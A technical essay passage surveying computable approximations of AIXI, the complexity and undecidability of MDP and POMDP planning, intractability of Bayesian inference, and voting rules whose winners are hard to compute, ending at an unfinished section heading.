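In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter suggests using AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate, much as game programs approximate a perfect search of the game tree. These approximations keep different parts of AIXI.

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose an action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A program that always gave the maximum estimate would always be chosen, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only programs it can prove never overestimate. After this initial search, choosing each action takes about t × 2^l steps. AIXItl is guaranteed to do at least as well as any program within these limits that has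 a short enough proof, as judged by AIXI's measure of expected reward. But even when l is 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, 2^l is about 10^30, which is far too many steps to run in practice.

Another approach changes the prior so that slow programs count for less. A speed prior might divide each program's weight by its running time. The table applies this to the four programs from the earlier example of approximating M.

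| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Next bit | Weight in M | Weight divided by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/80 |
| B | 2 | 100 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/400 |
| C | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2,000,000 |
| D | 3 | over 1,000,000 | unknown | 1/8 | under 1/8,000,000 |

The probability of a 1 is now about 0.167, and whatever D prints can change it by less than 1/100,000. The penalty makes the probability computable again because it limits how much unfinished programs can change it.

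Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter proved in 2016 that a speed prior can predict data whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. This guarantee no longer covers every computable source. Their algorithm for computing the prior takes doubly exponential time, and they showed that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Genewein and colleagues think versions of AIXI with such priors are still impractical.

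MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, was practical enough to play games. It replaces the universal mixture with context tree weighting (CTW), which averages over a huge class of models that predict the next bit from at most the last D bits. Updating this average takes time proportional to D for each bit. The program also replaces exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. Without being told the rules, it learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, several small mazes and a version of Pac-Man with limited vision.

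With unlimited samples, MC-AIXI-CTW's search converges to the best action under the CTW mixture. But this mixture leaves out some very simple environments, such as one that outputs a 1 at every position that is a square number and 0s everywhere else, which a short program can do. Once the gaps between the 1s are longer than D, the last D bits before each 1 are all 0s, so they can't be used to predict when the next 1 is due. MC-AIXI-CTW therefore keeps a version of AIXI's guarantee, but for a much smaller class of environments.

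Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to avoid the search over all action sequences. It uses a second mixture, over policies, to predict its own future actions, and *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that these predictions replace the search. Self-AIXI maximises only over its present action and averages over possible futures. Averages take much less computation to estimate than nested maxima. Ten thousand sampled futures give an action's value with a standard error of at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, however long the futures are. But the samples have to come from the universal mixture, so Self-AIXI is still uncomputable.

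The original proof that Self-AIXI is optimal also had a gap. It assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy is in its mixture of policies, which is hard to arrange because the policy depends on the mixture. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that the original paper never constructed a policy class with this property, and gives versions of the result that use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical component that answers questions about programs that can consult the same component. Kim and Lee remove other unjustified assumptions by having Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. They prove that it then eventually comes within ε of optimal, where ε depends on how often it acts at random.

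AIXI has a related problem when its environment contains other agents like itself. Genewein and colleagues note that because AIXI is uncomputable, no environment in its mixture can contain another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to environments that include other universal agents.

Kim and Lee also introduce AIQI, which has no model of the environment. It predicts directly from its history how much total reward will follow each action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Like Self-AIXI, it is guaranteed to come within ε of optimal eventually if its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards. For ε = 0.1 and a discount of 1% per step, the theorem allows at most one random action in 10,000 steps on average and requires predictions about 900 steps ahead. It doesn't limit how long the agent takes to come within ε of optimal.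 AIQI also lacks one of AIXI's guarantees, and can fail to learn good behaviour from a record of another agent's actions in cases where AIXI would succeed.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the outputs of random programs run with a time limit. If training minimised the average log loss perfectly, the probability the network gave each possible next bit would equal the fraction of outputs with the same beginning that continue with that bit. When the next bit is 1, this fraction is a time-limited version of M(x1)/M(x). Most of the computation then happens during training, and each prediction takes a modest, known amount.

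However, the guarantee now concerns the average rather than every sequence. If random programs print a certain sequence only once in 2⁵⁰ runs, M's total loss on it is 50 bits, but the network will almost certainly never see it in training and may predict it arbitrarily badly. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that fitting the training data, even data from a universal prior, does not determine what a network will do with new inputs. If such networks do well on new inputs, part of the reason must be a bias they had before training. The paper also describes a 2026 extension by Aditya Cowsik and colleagues, who evolve the program generator together with the network.

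### Language models as approximations of AIXI

In July 2026 AIXI Labs described large language models as the best known approximation to AIXI. The claim has two parts, because AIXI consists of a universal predictor and a planner that maximises reward.

The case for the predictor is stronger. Training a model to minimise log loss on text also trains it to compress text, and internet text reflects a vast range of processes and tasks. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest viewing this training as a form of universal compression with limited resources, which improves with scale. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* adds evidence that neural networks favour simple functions. In particular, Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a wide network with random weights disproportionately often computes functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks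 resemble short programs in some ways, but it remains open whether the bias favours short programs in general and whether it affects practical training methods.

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), Wan and Mei claim that ordinary language-model training approximates the Solomonoff prior. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim reply in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) that a later version of this argument explicitly assumes that the prior it constructs is already close to Solomonoff's, which is most of what needs to be proved.

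Any test of the claim needs a specific reference machine, because every computable predictor approximates Solomonoff induction on some machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proposes a machine with access to all the information that people already have. The paper proves that another predictor can do substantially better than Solomonoff induction on this machine only if its code contains additional information about the data. For a trained language model, the available information could include the training data. No one can compute Solomonoff induction on this machine, but comparing a model with a short program can show that the model falls short of it. If a 200-bit program with access to the same information predicts a new sequence with 1,000 bits less loss than the model, then the model is at least about 800 bits worse than Solomonoff induction.

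Zenil and colleagues ran a simpler test on 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They had the models predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and compared their losses with those of the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 1/10 can never have a loss more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, above the code's. Every model exceeded that limit on its worst 24-digit sequence. The gap between the model's loss and the code's was 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median and 128 for the worst.

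These gaps don't refute the claim, because the weight of 1/10 was chosen for the test. On a reference machine that needs 130 bits to describe the code, Solomonoff induction itself could trail the code by up to 130 bits. Whether the gap stops growing is more informative than its size. Over 256 digits, it settled at roughly 7 to 13 bits for the three models nearest the bound but kept growing for three others. The continued growth counts against those other three models, although the test covers only fairly small models that predict digits without intermediate reasoning.

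Zenil and colleagues also tested whether the models' predictions could come from any mixture of 177,591 simple programs, and rejected that possibility in 80 of 91 cases. Solomonoff induction would fail this test too, because its mixture includes programs outside that set.

There is less evidence about the planner. A model trained only on text predicts what a writer would put next, whereas AIXI chooses whatever leads to the most reward. Developers add reward through reinforcement learning, but usually for separate tasks rather than for the agent's whole future. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far such training, or software that adds explicit planning, turns a predictor into an agent like AIXI. They also list robust planning and continual learning among current models' weaknesses. To support the claim, researchers would have to show that language-model agents choose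 actions for their long-run expected reward under the models' own predictions. The slot-machine example suggests testing whether an agent gives up a sure reward for information exactly when the information is worth more, including when the benefit comes many steps later.

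## Exact Bayesian planning

AIXI's planning step takes a lot of computation, but AIXI is uncomputable because of its mixture over all environments. A designer can replace the mixture with one small model in which every probability is known. Planning in such a model is easy if the agent can see which state it is in, but if the state is hidden, planning is intractable over a fixed number of steps and can be undecidable over an unlimited number.

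### Planning with a visible state

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The Markov assumption is that, once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a lab. Each state specifies the robot's location (one of five), the lab's tidiness (one of five levels) and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot is holding coffee, so there are 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states.

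The planner works backwards from the last step. Let V_h(s) be the best expected total reward from step h onwards, starting in state s. Then:

V_h(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + Σ(s′) P(s′ | s, a) × V_{h+1}(s′)]

Here R is the reward, P is the probability of the next state s′, and V is zero after the last step. The robot has seven actions, so planning 100 steps ahead takes about 400 × 400 × 7 × 100 = 112 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second. The method is fast because it considers each state once per step and ignores how the robot got there.

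Planning in an MDP is in P. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that it is also among the hardest problems in P, so using many processors probably can't speed it up dramatically.

The input size in this result is the number of states. A model with 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states, even if its description fits on a page. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) reports that planning from such compact descriptions is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. This hardness doesn't depend on an unproved assumption like P ≠ NP, because EXP is known to be larger than P.

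### Planning with a hidden state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation whose probability depends on the state. It keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes's rule. If b is the current belief, the agent takes action a and then sees o, the new belief in s′ is proportional to

P(o | s′) × Σ(s) b(s) × P(s′ | s, a)

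A standard example has two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. The agent's probability that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.85 after one growl from the left, and to 0.97 after a second. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of −45 at the start, −6.5 after one growl and about 6.7 after two, so it is worth listening before opening a door.

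The belief contains everything in the history that matters for future decisions. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, but it has infinitely many states. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) describes two obstacles. The "curse of history" is that the number of histories grows exponentially with time. Even two actions and two observations give about 10³⁰ histories of 50 steps. The "curse of dimensionality" is that a sufficiently fine grid of beliefs has exponentially many points.

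Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning a limited number of steps ahead in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. If the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the model, an algorithm can explore the tree of actions and observations one branch at a time using polynomial memory.

The hardness proof starts from a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, and the first player wins if the formula is true. Deciding whether the first player can always win is PSPACE-complete. In the translation to a POMDP, the planner makes the first player's moves and sees the second player's moves, which are random. One of the formula's clauses is also chosen at random at the start and hidden from the planner. The planner succeeds if this clause is true at the end.

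The planner can't see the clause, so it can be certain of success only by satisfying every clause, not just that one, whatever values chance picks. This is possible exactly when the first player has a winning strategy. The model stays small because each state only has to record the hidden clause, which variable is set next, and whether the clause is true yet. With 50 variables and 200 clauses, there are about 20,000 states.

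If the first player has no winning strategy, the planner might fail on only one of about 7 billion combinations of a clause and chance's 25 values. So this proof only shows that it is hard to distinguish certain success from nearly certain success. Other proofs cover near-optimal planning, and Dobson and colleagues cite hardness results for both relative and additive errors.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited precomputation, an agent that uses polynomial time and memory while it acts most likely can't follow an optimal policy in general. Considering only policies with short descriptions makes the problem easier, but it is still intractable. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best policy with a short description is complete for NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Even calculating such a policy's expected reward is complete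 for PP, which also lies between NP and PSPACE.

Planning is even harder for several agents who receive different observations. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) places this problem at NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and attributes the added difficulty to the lack of a common belief state. If the agents can share all their observations, the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP.

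### Planning without a time limit

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), by Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon, proved that several infinite-horizon versions of the problem are undecidable. For example, no program can always determine whether a POMDP has a plan that reaches a goal with more than a given probability.

They relied on a theorem about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that make random choices as they read a string of symbols. By this theorem, no program can always decide whether some string makes such a machine accept with probability above a threshold. The same problem arises in planning for an agent that observes nothing, where each symbol is an action and the string is a plan. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three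 proofs of the theorem.

One of them, by Condon and Richard Lipton, forces the planner to write out a computation. It uses simple programs with two counters, for which the halting problem is already undecidable. The planner must produce a complete record of the program's run until it halts, with a counter value of 5 written as five copies of a symbol. A machine with few states then checks the record. It can't remember an arbitrarily large number, but it can compare two blocks of i and j symbols by picking one of four tests at random:

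- Two tests look for a mismatch. One tosses two coins for each symbol in the first block, and the other does the same for the second block.
- Two identical tests look for a match. Each tosses one coin for every symbol in both blocks.

A test gives a signal only if all its coins land heads. The probability of a mismatch signal is (4^(−i) + 4^(−j))/4, and the probability of a match signal is 2 × 2^(−i−j)/4. The two probabilities are equal if i = j. Otherwise a mismatch signal is at least 1.25 times as likely as a match signal.

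Signals are rare for long blocks, but the planner has unlimited time and can repeat the record. Adjusting the tests and combining many signals can make the best success probability almost 1 if the program halts and almost 0 if it doesn't, so even a rough approximation of this probability would solve the halting problem. Rote shows that the threshold problem remains undecidable even for one small, fixed machine with 11 states and 53 symbols, where only the starting probabilities vary.

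With discounting, a program can approximate the best value as closely as anyone likes. If the discount is 1% per step and rewards are at most 1, all rewards after 917 steps add up to less than 0.01, so the program can ignore them and solve a finite problem. Whether the value exceeds a threshold is still undecidable, because the program may never determine whether the value is slightly above the threshold or equal to it.

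| What the agent sees | Aim | Exact problem | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Reward over a fixed time, or discounted reward | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Observations only | Reward over a fixed time | PSPACE-complete | Computable but hard |
| Observations only | Discounted reward, no time limit | Undecidable | Computable |
| Observations only | Probability of ever reaching a goal | Undecidable | Impossible in general, even to within 1/3 |

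The last entry comes from *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the work of Madani, Hanks and Condon. The paper notes that two related problems are easier. A program can decide whether some plan reaches the goal with probability 1, and it can approximate the highest probability of avoiding bad states forever.

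### Learning the model while acting

In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the agent sees the state but doesn't know the transition probabilities. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) explains that the agent plans over "hyperstates", each of which combines the visible state with the agent's current beliefs about the model. Every action changes the state and provides information, and an optimal plan takes both effects into account.

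The simplest case is a bandit problem, which has only one state. Suppose there are two slot machines, or arms, and each pays 1 with an unknown fixed probability and otherwise pays 0. If all success rates are initially equally likely, the belief about an arm depends only on its numbers of successes and failures, and Laplace's rule gives the probability that the next pull succeeds. After 100 pulls, the two arms' four counts add up to 100, so there are C(103, 3) = 176,851 possible belief states. Including earlier stages, there are about 4.6 million, few enough for a computer to work backwards through all of them. With ten arms there are 20 counts, and storing one byte for each belief state after 100 pulls would take about five billion terabytes.

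| Arms | Belief states after 100 pulls | Index values needed for the first 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 176,851 | 10,302 |
| 3 | about 97 million | 15,453 |
| 5 | about 4.3 × 10¹² | 25,755 |
| 10 | about 4.9 × 10²¹ | 51,510 |

The last column refers to a method that John Gittins published in 1979 for discounted bandits with no time limit. It gives each arm a number, the Gittins index, that depends only on that arm's results. The best policy is to pull the arm with the highest index every time. Each arm has 5,151 possible pairs of counts with a total of at most 100, so the number of index values grows in proportion to the number of arms.

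The index is the sure payment per pull, λ, that would leave a player indifferent between taking it forever and trying the arm first, with the option of switching to the payment later. Suppose an arm either pays 1 every time, with probability 0.4, or never pays, and each step's rewards count 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. One pull reveals which kind of arm it is. As a fraction of the value of receiving 1 forever, trying the arm is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 × λ. Setting this equal to λ gives an index of about 0.87. A similar arm with a 0.2 probability of paying has an index of about 0.71, and an arm that always pays 0.5 has an index of 0.5. With these three arms, the best policy is to try the 0.4 arm, then the 0.2 arm if the first one fails, and take the sure 0.5 only if both fail, even though the sure arm has the highest expected payment on the first pull.

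The arms can be treated separately because an arm doesn't change while the player pulls another, and results from one arm carry no information about the others. The player only has to decide the order in which to collect the rewards, and discounting favours collecting the richest ones first. The theorem no longer holds in general if the arms share an unknown cause, if switching arms carries a penalty or if the number of pulls is fixed. Arumugam and Singh cite work that describes bandits as a unique setting in which Bayes-optimal planning is tractable.

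For more general problems, Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014), in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, call exact planning intractable "even for tiny state spaces", because the number of possible beliefs is unbounded and each step requires averaging over all the models that are still possible. Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn model at a time, requires less computation, but Guez and colleagues show how it can fail. In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a reward at one end, but doesn't know which end. If it draws a new model at every step, it wanders back and forth at random. Reaching an end 50 steps away takes 2,500 steps on average, while an optimal agent picks a direction and arrives in 50. Keeping each draw for longer solves this problem, but performs badly in other examples in the paper.

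They had more success with BAMCP, a program that searches over sampled futures and takes into account how its beliefs would change. They tested it on real data about 8,124 mushrooms, where eating an edible one earned 5, eating a poisonous one lost 15 and ignoring one earned nothing. Starting with no examples, BAMCP earned a positive total and did better than Thompson sampling with the same statistical model. BAMCP converges to the optimal policy with unlimited samples, but there is no guarantee of how good its policy is after a given number of samples. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar search with neural networks that learn to approximate the beliefs, but still describes computing the beliefs and planning with them as "both typically intractable".

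### The limits of approximation

An agent has to compute its beliefs before it can plan with them, and even computing them can be intractable. A Bayesian network represents many variables with a diagram showing which ones directly influence which others, and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. The usual task is to find the probability of one variable given the observed values of some others. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that this is NP-hard because a network can encode satisfiability. If fair coin flips set the variables of a logical formula, and another variable Y records whether the formula is true, then the probability that Y is true is greater than zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

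In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference is NP-hard too. Suppose a fast program could estimate any conditional probability with an error below some fixed ε < 1/2. We could use it to satisfy a formula as follows:

1. Ask for the probability that the first variable is true, given that Y is true.
2. If the estimate is above 1/2, the real probability is above zero, so some satisfying assignment makes the variable true. Set it to true.
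3. Otherwise the real probability is below 1, so some satisfying assignment makes the variable false. Set it to false.
4. Repeat for each remaining variable, given Y and the values already chosen.
5. Check the result. If the formula is satisfiable, this assignment satisfies it.

Random sampling doesn't avoid the problem. If only one assignment of 100 variables satisfies the formula, Y is true in an average of one sample in 2¹⁰⁰. Dagum and Luby's result also covers randomised programs, under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP.

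Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, finds that a single decision can be similarly hard. Unless one action is best in every state, making the Bayes-optimal choice is intractable in general, and this can hold even with few states, actions and possible signals. The difficulty can lie entirely in working out what a signal implies about the state.

These results are the background to a dispute in cognitive science. Many researchers model the mind as Bayesian and respond to the objection that Bayesian inference is intractable by saying that the brain approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation isn't enough. Their example is finding the most probable explanation of some observations, meaning the most likely combination of true and false hypotheses. It is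 NP-hard to find the best combination, to find one whose probability is close to the best, or to find one with a probability of at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

Kwisthout and colleagues accept that approximate algorithms often work well. They argue that these algorithms do so when the inputs are restricted to a class for which the problem is easy, and that researchers should identify the restriction and show that it holds. One such restriction is bounded treewidth, meaning roughly that the network's graph is close to a tree. With 1,000 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 10, an exact algorithm can use tables of about 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries instead of one table with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries.

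I think their argument is right about guarantees that must hold for every input, but a restriction can also be combined with an approximation. Huggins describes a later result by Dagum and Luby that does this. If the network's conditional probabilities are not too extreme, a randomised program can approximate the probabilities in polynomial time. That condition rules out the encoding of satisfiability, which relies on variables that are completely determined by other variables.

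### Restrictions that make POMDPs easier

Dobson and colleagues study planning over a fixed number of steps in decodable POMDPs. A POMDP is decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. For example, if each observation is compatible with at most three states, guessing among them at random gives ρ = 1/3. For any fixed ρ, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the optimum in quasipolynomial time, roughly n^(log n).

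The algorithm works because a correct guess makes everything before it irrelevant. If ρ = 0.2, the probability that at least one of the last 31 guesses was right is at least 99.9%. Since it is unknown which guesses were right, the planner keeps a probability distribution over how long ago the latest correct guess occurred. This distribution and the recent actions and observations are enough to approximate the belief. The hidden clause in the PSPACE-hardness proof violates the assumption, because no observation gives any information about it. With 200 clauses, ρ can be at most 1/200, and the exponent in the running time grows in proportion to 1/ρ.

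A designer can calculate the best ρ for a given model in polynomial time, so the assumption is easy to check. An earlier condition, observability, requires any two different beliefs about the state to produce sufficiently different distributions of observations. It implies decodability, but measuring how well a model satisfies it is NP-hard in one standard version. Quasipolynomial time is still long, since 1000^(log₂ 1000) is about 10³⁰. A much better general algorithm is unlikely. Dobson and colleagues cite a proof that, if satisfiability takes exponential time, some decodable problems require quasipolynomial time even for an error of 0.1.

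Restricting a problem with no time limit can make approximation possible without making it fast. In a revealing POMDP, the agent is certain to learn the exact state eventually. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) proves that approximating the best long-run average reward in this class is EXPTIME-complete (EXPTIME is also called EXP). A program can therefore compute the approximation, but no program can do so in polynomial time in every case.

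Fijalkow and colleagues study the probability of ever reaching a goal, which no program can approximate for POMDPs in general. They consider only posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Once an agent learns the state, it therefore knows the state from then on. The checking machine in the undecidability proof violates this condition because it tosses coins that the planner never sees. The tiger problem satisfies it if opening a door ends the game, since the tiger doesn't move.

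For this class, a program can approximate the best probability of reaching the goal to any chosen accuracy. The proof shows that an agent that stays long enough in one part of the model either can learn from its observations to distinguish states that behave differently or has only finitely many possible beliefs there. The theorem guarantees that the algorithm stops, but not that it stops quickly. The class also includes every problem where the agent sees the state and is uncertain only about which of finitely many known MDPs it is in, provided the true MDP never changes. Bayes-adaptive planning with a finite list of candidate models therefore avoids the worst of the undecidability results, as long as the true model is on the list.

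## Voting rules whose winner is hard to compute

Under several well-regarded voting rules, working out who won can be intractable even when all the ballots are known. Planning differs in that it is hard partly because the agent can't see everything it needs to know.

### Majority cycles and the Kemeny rule

A preference profile is a list of ballots, each ranking all the candidates. The majority margin of A over B is the number of voters who rank A above B minus the number who rank B above A. If majorities rank A above B, B above C and C above A, the three candidates form a majority cycle. Cycles can also include more than three candidates.

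The Kemeny rule, which John Kemeny introduced in 1959, chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. A ranking gets one disagreement each time it orders a pair of candidates differently from a voter. The candidate at the top of the chosen ranking is the winner. Suppose three voters cast the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB:

| Ranking | Disagreements with ABC | With BCA | With CAB | Total |
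|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| BCA | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| CAB | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| CBA | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ACB | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| BAC | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The three rankings that follow the cycle tie for first place, and the three reversed ones are worse.

With 20 candidates there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings to compare. In *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, Peters (2026) explains the difficulty by rewriting the total number of disagreements in terms of the majority margins. When voters are divided on a pair, a ranking that follows the majority disagrees only with the minority, and following the minority instead increases the total by the majority margin. In the example, following the majority on every pair would give a total of 3, but the cycle makes that impossible. ABC goes against one majority, for a total of 4, and CBA goes against two, for a total of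 5.

We can draw this as a directed graph, with an arrow from each candidate to every candidate it beats and the margin as the arrow's weight. Applying the Kemeny rule then means finding the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal leaves no cycles. This is the weighted feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard. Cycles can overlap, so reversing one arrow may break many of them, and reversing the lightest arrow in each cycle may give a much larger total than necessary.

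To prove that the Kemeny rule is just as hard, one must also show that an election can produce any such graph. Each arrow from A to B takes two voters. The first ranks A first, B second and the remaining candidates below them in some order. The second ranks the remaining candidates first, in the opposite order, then A, then B. These voters agree that A is better than B and cancel out on every other pair, so together they add only the arrow from A to B, with weight 2. A graph with 500 arrows becomes an election with 1,000 voters, and the best ranking shows which arrows to reverse.

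### The exact difficulty of finding a winner

Two other rules are based on the Condorcet winner. Dodgson's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of adjacent candidates in voters' rankings to become one. Young's rule, which H. P. Young proposed in 1977, elects the candidate who needs the fewest voters removed to become a Condorcet winner. In the three-voter cycle, every candidate needs one swap under Dodgson's rule and two removals under Young's.

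Deciding whether a given candidate wins is Θ₂ᵖ-complete for the Kemeny and Young rules as well as for Dodgson's, as Faliszewski and colleagues report, so one batch of questions to an NP oracle would be enough to settle it. For Dodgson's rule, the proof comes from Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*. It relies on a theorem of Klaus Wagner about lists of NP questions in which every "yes" comes before every "no". If a problem's answer can reveal whether the number of "yes" answers in any such list is odd, the problem is Θ₂ᵖ-hard. The proof has four steps:

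1. Turn each question into an election where a certain candidate needs k swaps if the answer is "yes" and k + 1 if it is "no".
2. Combine the elections for the odd-numbered questions into one large election where a candidate's score is the sum of the separate scores. Do the same for the even-numbered questions.
3. Compare the two scores. If the total number of "yes" answers is even, both groups contain equally many. If it is odd, the odd-numbered group contains one more. Apart from amounts known in advance, the comparison therefore shows whether the total is odd.
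4. Merge the two large elections into one, so that the candidate from one wins exactly when that candidate's score is no higher than the other's.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues conclude that Dodgson's winner problem is not NP-complete unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. If the hierarchy does not collapse to NP, some Dodgson winners have no short certificate, so election officials who knew the result could not always publish a proof that others could check quickly.

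For Young's rule, Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel (2001), in *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections*, start from the problem of deciding which of two collections contains more non-overlapping sets. Each set becomes a voter who ranks that set's elements above a candidate c. The other voters are so evenly divided that c can be the Condorcet winner in a large group only if the sets represented in that group don't overlap. The largest group in which c wins then has 2s + 1 voters, where s is the largest number of non-overlapping sets.

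Part of this hardness comes from treating voters as indivisible. Rothe and colleagues study a variant of Dodgson's rule that replaces each voter with q identical copies, divides the number of swaps by q, and lets q grow without limit. A program can find this variant's winner in polynomial time, and H. P. Young had already shown the same for a similar variant of his own rule. Copying every voter q times doesn't change the best ranking under the Kemeny rule, because it multiplies every ranking's disagreements by q.

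### The argument that fair rules are impractical

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*, proved that Dodgson's rule is NP-hard. Bartholdi's page at Georgia Tech, *Voting and social choice*, calls it a "delicious paradox" that a candidate's term might end before anyone could determine that the candidate had won. The 1989 paper also proposed a class of "impracticality theorems", which state that any fair voting scheme must require excessive computation in the worst case. For the Kemeny rule, the argument goes as follows:

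1. A fair rule is neutral, consistent and Condorcet.
2. The Kemeny rule is the only rule with all three properties.
3. Computing the Kemeny rule's result is NP-hard.
4. Therefore no fair rule has a polynomial-time program, unless P = NP.
5. A rule without a polynomial-time program is impractical.

Premise 2 is a theorem of Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*. It concerns rules that return one or more rankings, with more than one in the case of a tie, and it uses these definitions:

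- **Neutral:** the rule treats all candidates alike, so renaming the candidates on the ballots just renames them in the result.
- **Consistent:** if two separate electorates have any winning rankings in common, the combined electorate's winning rankings are exactly those.
- **Condorcet:** if a majority prefers A to B, no winning ranking places B immediately above A. If A and B tie, swapping them when they are next to each other turns a winning ranking into another winning ranking.

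The Kemeny rule has these properties. It is neutral because counting disagreements doesn't depend on the candidates' names. It is consistent because the disagreements of two electorates add up when they are combined, so a ranking that minimises both also minimises the sum. It is Condorcet because, if B is ranked just above A and a majority prefers A, swapping them reduces the total number of disagreements without affecting any other pair.

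To prove that no other rule qualifies, Young and Levenglick first show that the result can depend only on the margins. Suppose profiles P and Q have the same margins, and let R be a profile with the opposite margins. In Q and R together, every margin is zero, so the Condorcet property makes every ranking a winner. By consistency, adding Q and R to P doesn't change P's result, and likewise adding P and R to Q doesn't change Q's. Both additions produce the same combined electorate, so P and Q have the same result. The rest of the proof uses convex geometry to show that the Kemeny rule is the only margin-based rule with all three properties.

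Anyone who wants a ranking with these properties must therefore accept NP-hardness. Premise 1 is less secure when the election is meant to choose a single winner. One might then expect consistency to apply to winners, so that if two towns each elect A, they also elect A when they vote together. Young and Levenglick prove that no rule can meet this condition and also elect a Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

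An example with nine voters in two towns shows the conflict. In the first town, two voters cast each of the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB. Suppose the rule elects A there, perhaps in a tie. (If it doesn't elect A, we can relabel the candidates.) In the second town, two voters cast ACB and one casts CAB, so A is the Condorcet winner. Consistency requires the two towns together to elect A alone. But in the combined vote, C beats both A and B by five votes to four, so C is the Condorcet winner.

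The Kemeny rule also elects C here, so it doesn't satisfy consistency for winners. It still satisfies consistency for rankings, which requires nothing here because the two towns have no winning ranking in common. No rule for choosing winners can both satisfy consistency and always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, so a designer has to give up one of these properties, and the resulting rule can be easy to compute. Borda's rule, which awards points for positions on the ballots, is consistent but sometimes fails to elect the Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise victories, always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one but isn't consistent. Both are quick to compute. The claim that every fair rule is impractical therefore depends on a definition of fairness that suits rankings better than single winners. Premise 5 also needs more support than NP-hardness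 provides, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case.

### Three voters are enough

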